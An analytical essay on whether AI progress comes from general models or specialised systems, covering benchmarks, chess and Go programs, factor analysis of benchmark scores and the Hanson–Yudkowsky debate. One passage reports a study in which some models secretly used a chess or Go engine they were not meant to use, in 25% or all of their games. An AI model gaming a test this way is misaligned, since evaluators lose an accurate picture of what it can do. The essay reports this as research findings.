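This was a large change in one year, but it was not a controlled comparison, because the problems differed and the companies did not publish how much compute they used. Gemini also had some specialised preparation, as Google had given it a collection of good solutions and general hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. Specialised systems improved too. Harmonic's Aristotle, which searches for proofs in Lean and has a separate geometry solver, also solved five of the 2025 problems. The general models had therefore caught up in score, and they had the practical advantage of not needing the problems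 translated.

By 2026 general models were working on research mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and had contributed to solving long-standing open problems. OpenAI also offers Astra for programming, browsing and office work. This is strong evidence that one model can combine breadth with expert skill. It does not show how much better Astra is than a specialised prover such as AlphaProof, which cannot take FrontierMath directly because the test requires definite answers rather than formal proofs.

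The solution of the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is harder to classify. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to OpenAI's work with systems trained by reinforcement learning, but developers can use that method to train either a general model or a specialised prover such as AlphaProof.

### Finance and medicine

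BloombergGPT was an early test of whether a company with excellent data could beat general models in its own field. The model, which Bloomberg described in March 2023, had 50 billion parameters and was trained on about 363 billion tokens of financial text and a similar amount of general text. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared published results on several tasks. On a test of questions about financial reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people, places and companies.

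GPT-4 was a newer model and was almost certainly trained with far more compute. The result shows that hundreds of billions of tokens of financial text did not make up for the difference between the models, though the text may still have been useful.

In medicine, a general model also outscored a specialised one. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model with extra medical training, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions like those in the US medical licensing exam. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, got 90.2% from GPT-4 without further training. They showed it similar solved questions, had it reason step by step and combined several of its answers. These methods required more computation per question, and the two models also differed in compute and training data.

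More recently, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. All three general models did better than the products on 1,000 test items. But doctors also use such products to find trustworthy sources quickly, and a test of answers does not measure that well.

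A small specialised model can still be the better choice when it is good enough and much cheaper. In *When Smaller Models Win*, an article on O'Reilly's website, Rosenblat (2026) points out that developers can adapt such a model on an ordinary graphics card and run it themselves. They can then restrict its outputs, for example to legal chess moves. Rosenblat accepts that a large general model is often best early in a project, when a company is still working out what it needs.

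### Weather and protein structure

Specialised systems have a much clearer lead in weather forecasting. *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) introduced DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network trained on 39 years of weather records. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading European physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, while the physics-based forecast needed a supercomputer.

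That comparison was between two specialised systems. A language model would struggle to write out such a forecast. GraphCast describes the atmosphere with 227 numbers at each of about a million points, or roughly 235 million numbers, and produces a new set for every six hours of the forecast. At one token per number, a ten-day forecast of 40 steps would take more than 9 billion tokens.

GraphCast still relied on physical knowledge, because its training records came from a physics model that filled the gaps between real measurements. The case also does not favour the narrowest possible system. Microsoft's Aurora is a general model within one field. It first learned from many kinds of atmospheric data, and its developers then adapted it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical cyclones.

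Researchers have compared AlphaFold 2, a highly specialised system for predicting protein structure, with ESMFold, which is more general. AlphaFold 2 uses the sequences of related proteins from many species, because parts that change together during evolution are often close together in the folded protein. Its network also has a good deal of geometry built in. ESMFold uses a language model trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, and it needs only the sequence of the protein whose structure it is predicting.

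Lin, Akin and colleagues (2023), who developed ESMFold, compared it with AlphaFold 2 on proteins from a 2020 prediction contest. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, ESMFold averaged 0.68 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.85. On a set of more routine proteins, they scored 0.83 and 0.88 respectively. ESMFold was up to 60 times faster on short proteins, which made it useful for scanning hundreds of millions of sequences. The researchers did not match the two systems' training compute, and both systems worked only on proteins.

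AlphaFold 3 (2024) relies less on related proteins and has less built-in geometry than its predecessor, but it also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and drugs. It is still specialised in molecules, which fits Goldfeder and colleagues' point that developers can build less domain knowledge into a system and still keep it specialised.

### Chess and Go

In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was the highest-rated general model on the website *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, at 2243. That is the level of a strong tournament player but well below a grandmaster. GPT-6 Astra had 1996 and Claude Fable 5.2 had 1867. These ratings are rough. Gemini had played only 13 games, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 2038 to 2449.

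Progress has been irregular. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 model that continues the list of moves without reasoning, is rated 1643. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is rated 378 when it reasons at length, about the same as a program that plays random legal moves. General models also differ in which games they play well. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested, without tools, ten models from late 2025 and earlier. Gemini 3 Pro was the best at chess but lost money at poker, where GPT-5.2 was the best.

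Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, compared general models with Queen, a small model that they had built for chess. Each model played 32 games against the same eight chess programs:

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Median human grandmaster | 2730 |
| Queen (4 billion parameters) | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| C1-4B (another small model tuned for chess) | lost every game |

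The two sets of ratings are not interchangeable. With the same amount of reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 2071 in this test and 1587 on the website. Within the test, Queen led Gemini by almost 500 rating points, so it would be expected to win about 95% of the points in games between them.

Much of this strength comes from the chess engine Leela. Queen feeds the internal numbers of a Leela neural network into a small language model. Bhaskar and colleagues first trained the connections between the two on questions about chess positions. Queen then learned to write explanations from examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol, and improved over seven rounds of further training. In each round, Queen analysed the positions after its most promising moves, another language model combined these analyses into one explanation, and Queen learned from the result. Stockfish helped to filter out bad moves.

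After the training on GPT-5.6 Sol's examples but before the seven rounds, the researchers tested a version that received a written list of the pieces instead of Leela's numbers. The list contained the same information about the board, but the rating fell from 1782 to 514, the rating they assign to a model that loses every game. C1-4B's defeats also show that tuning a small language model for chess is not enough by itself.

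Leela's network has a rating of 2987 without search, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). It should therefore win about 84% of the points against Queen. Unlike Leela's network, Queen also gives explanations, but these were weaker than its moves. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged how well each model used chess concepts, it gave Queen 2.76 out of 5 and its own explanations 3.61. A model may favour its own style, but Gemini also scored higher than Queen, with 3.30.

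The test did not match compute, data or cost. The general models are far larger, but Queen's training drew on both Leela and Stockfish. The strongest specialised programs are much further ahead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings, on a different scale, of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with search. A game played by GPT-6 Astra at a high level of reasoning costs at least $1.58, while Stockfish is free and runs on a home computer.

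In Go, the gap appears to be larger. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested language models on life-and-death problems, in which the player must find the one move that saves or kills a group. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 80.0% of the easy problems when given four moves to choose from, but 19.0% of the hard ones when it had to find the move itself. Kimi-K2.5, the best openly available model on the easy four-choice problems, solved 52.0% and 4.4% in the same two tests. Most models searched moves more like a program with no sense of which are promising than like KataGo. Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from February 2026, so newer models may do better.

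Small language models can learn Go from KataGo. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained LoGos, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 10 million positions that KataGo had analysed, mixed with reasoning examples from mathematics and programming. In a test of 1,000 positions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model tested, chose one of KataGo's preferred moves 34.3% of the time. A version of KataGo that imitates human beginners did so 67.4% of the time, and LoGos 88.1%.

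The data were far from matched, since LoGos had learned from KataGo, the program that defined the right answers. It may also have learned KataGo's mistakes about rings. The training did not make LoGos much worse at other things. It scored 93.2% on a mathematics test and 37.9% on difficult science questions, compared with 92.6% and 39.9% for the standard general version of the same base model. Goldfeder and colleagues expected tasks to compete for a network's capacity, but any such effect was small here.

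### General models that use specialised tools

A general model does not have to learn chess if it can use an engine. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a test in which five general models could consult the chess engine Leela. For each position, Leela returned its five best moves, the chances of a win, draw or loss, and the likely continuations. The models had to judge how difficult or interesting a puzzle was, explain moves and write commentary. GPT-5.1 did best overall, although all five models had the same engine, instructions and settings. The choice of model still mattered because an engine's evaluation does not show what a person would find difficult or interesting.

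A formal proof checker such as Lean only confirms or rejects a proof, whereas a chess engine supplies judgement that the general model lacks. With Lean, the general model still has to find the proof, but people no longer have to trust its reasoning, provided the formal statement matches what they meant. Running a program against test cases is a weaker check of the same sort, which o3 learned to do by itself.

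General models can also build specialised systems. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench*, gave ten language models an hour each to write a program that plays the video game StarCraft. The models could run practice games and study the records to improve their code. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the best programs on average, with almost equal scores. The programs play without the models that wrote them, so they can run quickly and use little compute.

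Access to tools makes it harder to tell what a general model can do alone. Phan and colleagues asked models to win chess or Go games against another model, and left an accessible file that showed how to reach an engine. GPT-6 Astra cheated in 25% of these games and Grok 4.7 in all of them, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. A test of unaided play therefore has to block access to engines as well as ask models not to use them.

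### Why specialised systems lead in some fields

One explanation is that specialised systems stay ahead where the data are not text, where speed matters, or where a precise simulator can provide unlimited practice. Each condition fits some of the evidence, but only speed works well as a general rule.

General models still play chess and Go far below the level of specialised programs, even though the moves are easy to write as text. LoGos received Go positions as written lists of moves and became much better once it had enough good examples. It had lacked expert training data in a form suited to learning. Weather is different, because there is too much data for text to be practical.

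Speed gives specialised systems a more lasting advantage. Stockfish evaluates millions of positions in the time a language model takes to write a few words, and GraphCast produces hundreds of millions of numbers in about a second. Even NVIDIA's contest team had to trade accuracy for speed by using a compressed version of its model. The compressed version earned 52.8% of the IOI 2025 points on a single try, compared with 59.4% for the uncompressed one, but it ran 3.7 times as fast and could write more programs before time ran out.

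A precise simulator or checker also helps general models. They have caught up most clearly in programming and formal mathematics, where answers can be tested exactly. AI companies have trained their models heavily on such problems, partly because the answers are easy to check. Go has equally exact rules, but nobody has published a comparable effort to teach it to a leading general model. The present gap in Go is therefore weak evidence of how well such a model could play if a company trained it on millions of games.

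## Whether abilities rise together across domains

Training a leading general model on millions of Go games would probably make it much better at Go, but might not make it better at mathematics. If progress comes from general principles, scores in unrelated domains should rise together, and training in one domain should help in others. If it comes from many separate pieces of engineering, each ability should improve only when someone works on it. Researchers have tested this by comparing many models' scores across domains, and by training models in one domain and testing them in another.

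### How to measure a shared factor

The usual method starts with a table of models and benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The scores in this one are invented:

| Model | Maths | Programming | Law | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 60 | 40 |

A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise exactly in step and 0 when they have no tendency to rise or fall together. Here, maths has a correlation of 0.9 with both programming and law, and programming and law have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Chess has a correlation of 0 with all three, because only model C plays it well and C is average at everything else.

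A principal component analysis measures how much of the table one shared factor can explain:

1. Rescale each column so that its average is 0 and its variance (the average squared distance from that average) is 1. Call the result *z*ᵢⱼ for model *i* on test *j*.
2. Give each test a weight *w*ⱼ, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1, and calculate *G*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*z*ᵢⱼ for each model.
3. Choose the weights that make *G* vary as much as possible between models. This *G* is the first component.
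4. Divide the variance of *G* by the number of tests, which is the total variance in the rescaled table.

For maths, programming and law, the weights are nearly equal and *G* has a variance of 2.73, so the first component explains 2.73/3, or 91%, of the variation. With three unrelated tests and many models, it would explain about a third. Adding chess leaves *G* unchanged but lowers its share to 2.73/4, or 68%. The share therefore depends on which tests are included as well as on the models.

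### Shared factors in real scores

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto applied this method to 77 base models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Base models have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and the use of several languages. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together about 97%. The second component emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mostly programming.

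These components also predicted results beyond the eight tests they summarise. Ruan and colleagues used the scores of weaker models to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would do on tasks that take many steps. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), predictions of this kind were more accurate than those based only on compute or parameter count.

Later analyses used newer models and harder tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covered benchmarks created since 2023, including video games, computer-aided design and work on real software. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single shared factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results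 on all five main benchmarks. It also cites Ilić and Gignac's analysis of 591 models.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Explained by first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues, 2024 | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | those with at least 8 scores | created since 2023 | about 50% |
| Krakauer, 2026 | 19 | 5 | 90% |

For comparison, a single factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in people's intelligence test scores. The shares for models are not strictly comparable with one another, because a short list of similar tests produces a higher share than a long and varied one. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores, which adds noise.

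Epoch AI calculated how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or programming, and 0.68 for two in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore helps predict its rank on a programming test almost as much as it helps predict its rank on another mathematics test.

### Why scores might rise together

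Newer models are better at nearly everything, so scores on any two tests will be correlated if the table contains both old and new models. Krakauer corrected for this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing only how far each model scored above or below the line. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Release dates therefore explain part of the shared factor, but models that are good for their age in one domain still tend to be good for their age in others.

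Much of the rest may be due to model size and training data. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each family of models, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Krakauer adds that developers train their models on overlapping collections of web text. The compute result supports the case for general methods, since one resource raises many scores at once. But it doesn't show that learning law helps a model with mathematics, because a larger model could have learned more of both.

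Abilities may also rise together because developers work on every domain separately. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, with a "contingent" one, in which each ability needs its own work and developers do it all because customers want it. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is weak evidence for the contingent world. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents. If a single ability determined performance in every domain, that work should have made Claude equally outstanding at mathematics. The evidence is weak because the component was only borderline statistically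 significant.

The choice of tests and models also favours finding a shared factor. Researchers mostly write benchmarks that language models can attempt, and the analyses leave out tasks such as predicting the weather from 235 million numbers. Epoch AI kept only models with at least eight scores, which excludes Stockfish, AlphaFold and every other program that does one thing. These analyses therefore show that general models differ mainly in overall level, but they cannot show that progress in AI as a whole has been general. The *ADELE technical blog* similarly objects that earlier studies found either one factor or three because their tests did not cover a wide enough range of abilities.

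Krakauer argues that the shared factor has begun to split as developers train models specifically for reasoning. On four benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released since September 2024. The later group contained only four models, so the drop may be due to chance. Models released close together also differ less in overall performance, which lowers the share of variation the factor explains even if nothing else has changed.

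Krakauer's other sign of specialisation is weaker than it looks. After he removed the shared factor from five benchmarks, the remaining differences had an average correlation of −0.24. But the shared factor is nearly an equally weighted average of the five scores, so removing it forces what is left to add up to about zero. A model that is above its own average on one test must then be below it on others. If the tests have equal amounts of variation left, this alone produces an average correlation of −0.25.

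### Training on games and testing on mathematics

Abilities in two domains may rise together because training in one improves the other, or because both improve with model size and data. To distinguish these explanations, researchers can train one copy of a model in one domain, test it in the other, and compare its results with those of copies trained differently.

DeepMind's Gato (2022) was an early attempt to combine very different domains in one network. It had about 1.2 billion parameters and learned 604 tasks by imitation, including playing Atari games, describing pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. On more than 450 of them, it reached at least half of the expert's score. A network can do this by learning many skills separately, so Gato's breadth was not itself evidence that learning one task helped it with others. When DeepMind trained it further on a few new tasks, its earlier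 training helped with some but not with the Atari game *Boxing*.

Researchers have recently tested whether games can teach a language model to reason. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had models play tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a negotiation game against themselves, then tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems and two sets of general questions. The average score of a base model with 4 billion parameters rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although its new training had included no mathematics.

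In one control, a copy that imitated 25,000 games by a stronger model reached 39.7%. In others, training against an opponent that moved at random did not work, and training against a fixed opponent helped only until the model learned to exploit it. Liu and colleagues also used a language model to look for reasoning habits in the written answers. Working through cases one by one appeared in 72% of the games late in training and in 71% of the mathematics solutions. Calculating expected values appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions.

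Models that had already received more training gained much less. Three base models gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points, while a Llama model trained to follow instructions gained 2.0 and one already trained to reason gained 1.4. Some of the base models' gains may therefore have come from learning to use abilities they already had. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that tests can underestimate a base model's starting accuracy because the questions are in a format the model has not learned.

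Some models also improve for reasons unrelated to the content of their training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama models or made them worse. One proposed explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test before. When researchers gave it the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems from memory, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. Most of the experiments with games also use Qwen models, though usually newer ones. However, training against random opponents failed, which suggests that Liu and colleagues' gains had a different cause.

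The results also vary between laboratories. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, reran SPIRAL's training with its official code. On one mathematics contest, their trained model scored 45%, below the base model's 50%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The contest has only 40 problems, so the drop Feng and colleagues found is a difference of two problems. A model trained with their own method, which gave extra reward for abstract reasoning as judged by GPT-4, scored 60%.

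Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding control in *GameSmith*. A language model wrote 26 new games, and a program checked that they worked. A 4-billion-parameter model then learned from a larger model's play, which raised its average on 13 benchmarks from 45.5% to 62.5%. Training it instead on the same amount of the larger model's reasoning about other subjects raised the average to 60.8%. About nine tenths of the gain therefore came from imitating a better model and did not depend on games. Self-play then raised the game-trained model's average from 62.5% to 64.9%.

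Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, compared domains directly. They used the same reinforcement learning procedure to train copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 game tasks, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems. All the copies then answered the same 3,100 reasoning puzzles:

| Training | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| none | 56.0% |
| programming | 59.0% |
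| mathematics | 62.3% |
| games | 63.5% |

Training on games did slightly better than training on mathematics, but each was run only once, and another run might reverse the order. The model trained on games did not improve on mathematics contests, where it scored 78.4% compared with 78.6% before, and it showed no clear change on two tests of repairing software. It improved more on short puzzles, some of which were games, than on tasks that looked less like its training.

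Whether training in one domain improves a model's abilities in others depends on how the model is trained as well as what it is trained on. *Play to Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on simple arcade games improved a model's visual mathematics, while imitating recorded games of *Snake* made it worse. In *ChessArena* (2025), chess training improved results on a mathematics contest and logic puzzles, but some versions of the training lowered scores in programming or mathematics. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 models with strong mathematics scores and found that only some were also better in other domains. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better in those domains than models trained by imitation.

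Transfer is therefore real but mostly modest, at least in small models. This gives developers a reason to include games in general training, but it does not suggest that perfecting a Go program would be an efficient way to improve anything else.

### Uneven abilities

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's AI agents succeeded at tasks from its researchers' own work. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code to serve models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, adds rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models.

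These differences matter to anyone deciding what to delegate, but they do not contradict a shared factor. Writing code to serve models may be harder than watching a training run. Principal component analysis removes such differences when it rescales each column, so two tests can have a correlation of 1 even if every model scores 50 points lower on one of them. A better test would be whether each new model improves on all these tasks at once. The overall success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, but OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved.

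Tasks on which better models do worse are stronger evidence against a single ability. Chess is one example. Epoch AI recommends testing the deep view with an unusual task that developers have not trained for, and chess is close to that. On the chess website described earlier, a language model from 2023 is rated far above GPT-5.5, which is better at almost everything else. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's o3 reached a rating of only 758 at its low reasoning setting, although o3 was outstanding in programming contests. The best general models have since become much stronger at chess, but their improvement at chess has not tracked their other abilities.

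The form of a task can matter as much as its subject. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a memory game in which they had to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes they had ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only pictures of the boxes, and 0.99 when the researchers added a written description of the same information. People did about equally well with both forms. The models therefore had the reasoning ability for the game but could not use it reliably with pictures.

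## Forecasts made from each view and how they turned out

Long before anyone could test a language model, people disagreed about whether AI progress would be general. The fullest record is a debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, which began on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 and continued until 2013. They debated "foom", a scenario in which one AI improves itself so quickly that it soon far surpasses everything else in the world. To do so, each had to explain where he thought AI progress came from.

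In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the forum writer 1a3orn searched this record for predictions that later events could test. The quotations in the table come from the passages 1a3orn collected.

| Question | Yudkowsky: a few general principles | Hanson: many specific parts |
|---|---|---|
| Where do gains come from? | design, and "architecture is mostly about deep insights" | "vast mental content and computational resources" |
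| How sudden are they? | "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" | gradual, from "thousands of small insights" |
| How far apart are developers? | far, because improvements "are likely to stay local" | close, because firms "match standards and share sources" |
| What does a new domain cost? | little, for a system "able to learn many different jobs" | a lot, since "you must master those details" |
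| How reliable are the systems? | rare cases need little separate work (inferred) | each rare case may need its own work (inferred) |

Neither man made a forecast about reliability in these passages, so the last row is an inference. If competence comes from a few principles, a system that has them should handle a strange position about as well as an ordinary one, but if it comes from a mass of details, the system will fail wherever one is missing.

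The two positions do not exactly match the choice between specialised and general systems. Hanson expected many domain-specific tools, but he also stressed compute and accumulated human knowledge, which developers later used to build general models.

### When a program would beat a Go professional

In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years or even longer before a computer beat people at Go. In March 2014 Crazy Stone, a program by Rémi Coulom, beat the professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap. When Wired asked Coulom that May how long it would take to win without a handicap, he guessed ten years, adding that he did not like making predictions. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 17 months later.

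A simple extrapolation would have been much more accurate than predicting 2024. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later pointed out that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. At that rate, a four-stone handicap would have disappeared by about 2018, although one handicap game is a weak basis for a forecast.

Believing in fast progress did not guarantee a good forecast either, because a general view of where progress comes from is not enough to predict when it will happen. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting that it would improve more slowly than it did.

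### What Hanson and Yudkowsky expected in 2008

Hanson reasoned from the history of other technologies, in which big insights are rare and most of the value comes from small improvements. He saw promise in Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world by hand, such as that a certain person is an engineer. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He proposed replacing every English name in such a system with a meaningless symbol and seeing what it could still do. He argued that Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before, but Cyc would be shown to contain almost no knowledge of the world.

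Yudkowsky reasoned partly from evolution. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, but he thought better algorithms explained most of the difference in ability. He guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from human level, and that a mind as capable as a person's could run on a 2008 desktop computer. Hanson answered that language had made people powerful by letting them accumulate culture. He expected the rest of humanity to outcompete a group of people with better-designed brains who were isolated in a forest.

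Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AI systems could share what they learned. Yudkowsky expected that two systems that had each learned about apples would store the knowledge in forms the other could not use. Hanson expected designs to become more alike as people found out what worked, which would make sharing easier.

### AlphaGo Zero and Hanson's reply

When AlphaGo Zero surpassed earlier versions without using human games, Yudkowsky argued that this favoured his side. He stressed that the program did without human Go knowledge and that a single laboratory had pulled far ahead of everyone else. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any person, without improving their own design.

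Hanson replied that simple, general tools with superhuman performance were nothing new, since computers have long sorted lists and fitted lines to data better than people can. But software that does a broad job combines many such tools with much complicated detail. He granted that AlphaGo Zero was an impressive new tool, but he thought it was little evidence of how many tools an AI with human-level skills across the economy would need.

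Hanson had made a related argument about AlphaGo in 2016. A small, secretive team can sometimes make a large advance in one product, but a country's economy grows more steadily because its growth is averaged over many products. An AI with skills as broad as an economy's should therefore progress more like a country than a single product. He asked people who expected otherwise to collect data on many software projects and show that some kinds of AI advanced in unusually large steps.

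Some readers thought Hanson was dismissing the evidence too easily, because AlphaGo Zero also did without the complicated combinations of parts that earlier game programs relied on. That is a fair point, but it concerns one game. Hanson himself suggested a better test, the complexity of the broadest systems, and language models have since given mixed results on it. 1a3orn describes GPT-3 as mostly one giant transformer, which is much simpler than Hanson's picture of broad software. But most of the knowledge in such a model comes from an enormous body of human writing, which fits his emphasis on content. His estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress now looks much too long.

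In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, a reader called gjm made a more precise forecast. gjm doubted that AlphaGo's approach would suit chess, where fast search and a simple count of the pieces already worked well, and suspected that chess programs would do best with no neural network at all. AlphaZero beat Stockfish within weeks. gjm then calculated that AlphaZero's hardware advantage might explain the result, so the suspicion could still be right. It became untenable in 2020, when adding a small neural network made Stockfish itself stronger. Knowing a lot about chess had led gjm to underestimate a method developed outside it, although gjm was right that speed would remain important.

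### Comprehensive AI Services

In 2019 the researcher Eric Drexler made the most developed case for many systems in a report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that AI would probably develop as a growing collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a part. Some services would help people develop new ones. Together, these "comprehensive AI services", as Drexler called them, could eventually do anything a general intelligence could, without a single agent pursuing its own goals across all domains.

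Drexler's picture of many specialised AI services is hard to score because it was mainly an argument about what was possible. It has held up less well in one respect, since the same trained model now translates, writes programs and solves research problems. In other respects it has held up well. General models use chess engines and proof checkers, separate systems forecast the weather, and AI is helping to automate AI research. Drexler also hoped that limiting systems to narrow tasks would make them easier to control. KataGo shows that a narrow task does not by itself make a system robust, although its failures affect only games of Go.

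### Whether Go showed a jump or a neglected problem

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over the same history. Christiano thought that Go had improved quickly because few people had worked on it seriously before. DeepMind then spent far more on engineering and compute than any earlier team. To measure the jump, he compared DeepMind's best Go program of 2017 with the best programs of 2012:

1. Before DeepMind, Go programs had gained about 200 Elo points a year.
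2. DeepMind's program was about 3,200 points stronger than the programs of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at the old rate.
3. It arrived after five years, so it was 11 years early.
4. At least two of those years came from more computing power during games, and ratings based on self-play exaggerate differences between strong programs.

Even Christiano, who was arguing for smooth progress, thought that Go had jumped ahead by about ten years, though he wavered between several totals before settling on that figure. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had picked the measure of progress in hindsight to make the trend look smooth, but Christiano replied that his graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014.

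Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed more about what this meant for AI as a whole. Christiano expected such jumps in small fields, and thought they became rare once a technology was important enough for many people to compete to improve it. Yudkowsky thought that AI might have little effect on the economy until it passed a threshold, and then a very large effect. He noted that someone with 95% of the technology needed to build an artificial bacterium does not get 95% of the effect. He cited nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers' aeroplane as precedents. Christiano answered that the first aeroplane needed much improvement before it mattered, and that the atomic bomb had taken years and tens of billions of dollars.

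Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky kept counting AlphaGo as a success for his view without offering forecasts that could fail. The complaint was reasonable, because Yudkowsky had not predicted AlphaGo, but Christiano's explanation also came after the event. A fairer test is whether big jumps became rare once AI was a large industry, as Christiano's view implies they should.

### The 2023 scoring and the position in late 2026

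1a3orn found five predictions from the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate that were fairly easy to judge, and awarded three to Hanson and two to Yudkowsky. Others were too vague to award with confidence. The last column of the table gives the position in late 2026.

| Question | 1a3orn in 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Yudkowsky (no) | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky (yes) | Yudkowsky, more clearly |
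| Would AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Hanson (yes) | Hanson in part |
| Would improvements in one project help others? | Hanson (yes) | Hanson |
| Would algorithms matter much more than compute? | Hanson (no) | Hanson, less clearly |
| Would human knowledge matter little, given the right design? | unclear | Hanson for language, Yudkowsky for Go |
| Would progress come from a few big insights? | leaning to Hanson (no) | leaning to Hanson |

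**Sharing** drew the strongest objections. 1a3orn pointed out that developers reuse trained networks in new products and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights. One commenter replied that averaging works only for certain image generators, and that language models can learn from each other's outputs but not their internal knowledge. The chess model Queen, which reads a Leela network's internal numbers, is now a counterexample, although its developers had to train the connection. Developers now commonly train one model on another's answers, which spreads abilities between developers without copying knowledge directly.

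In 1a3orn's view, Yudkowsky was most clearly wrong about **compute**, because the progress that began in 2012 depended on far larger training runs. A 2008 desktop could do perhaps 50 billion calculations a second, and would need more than 60 million years to do the 10^26 calculations of a large training run today. Yudkowsky's estimate was of the compute needed to run a mind, not to train one, so this does not refute it. But the estimate would have been a poor guide for someone who wanted to build AI with the methods that worked.

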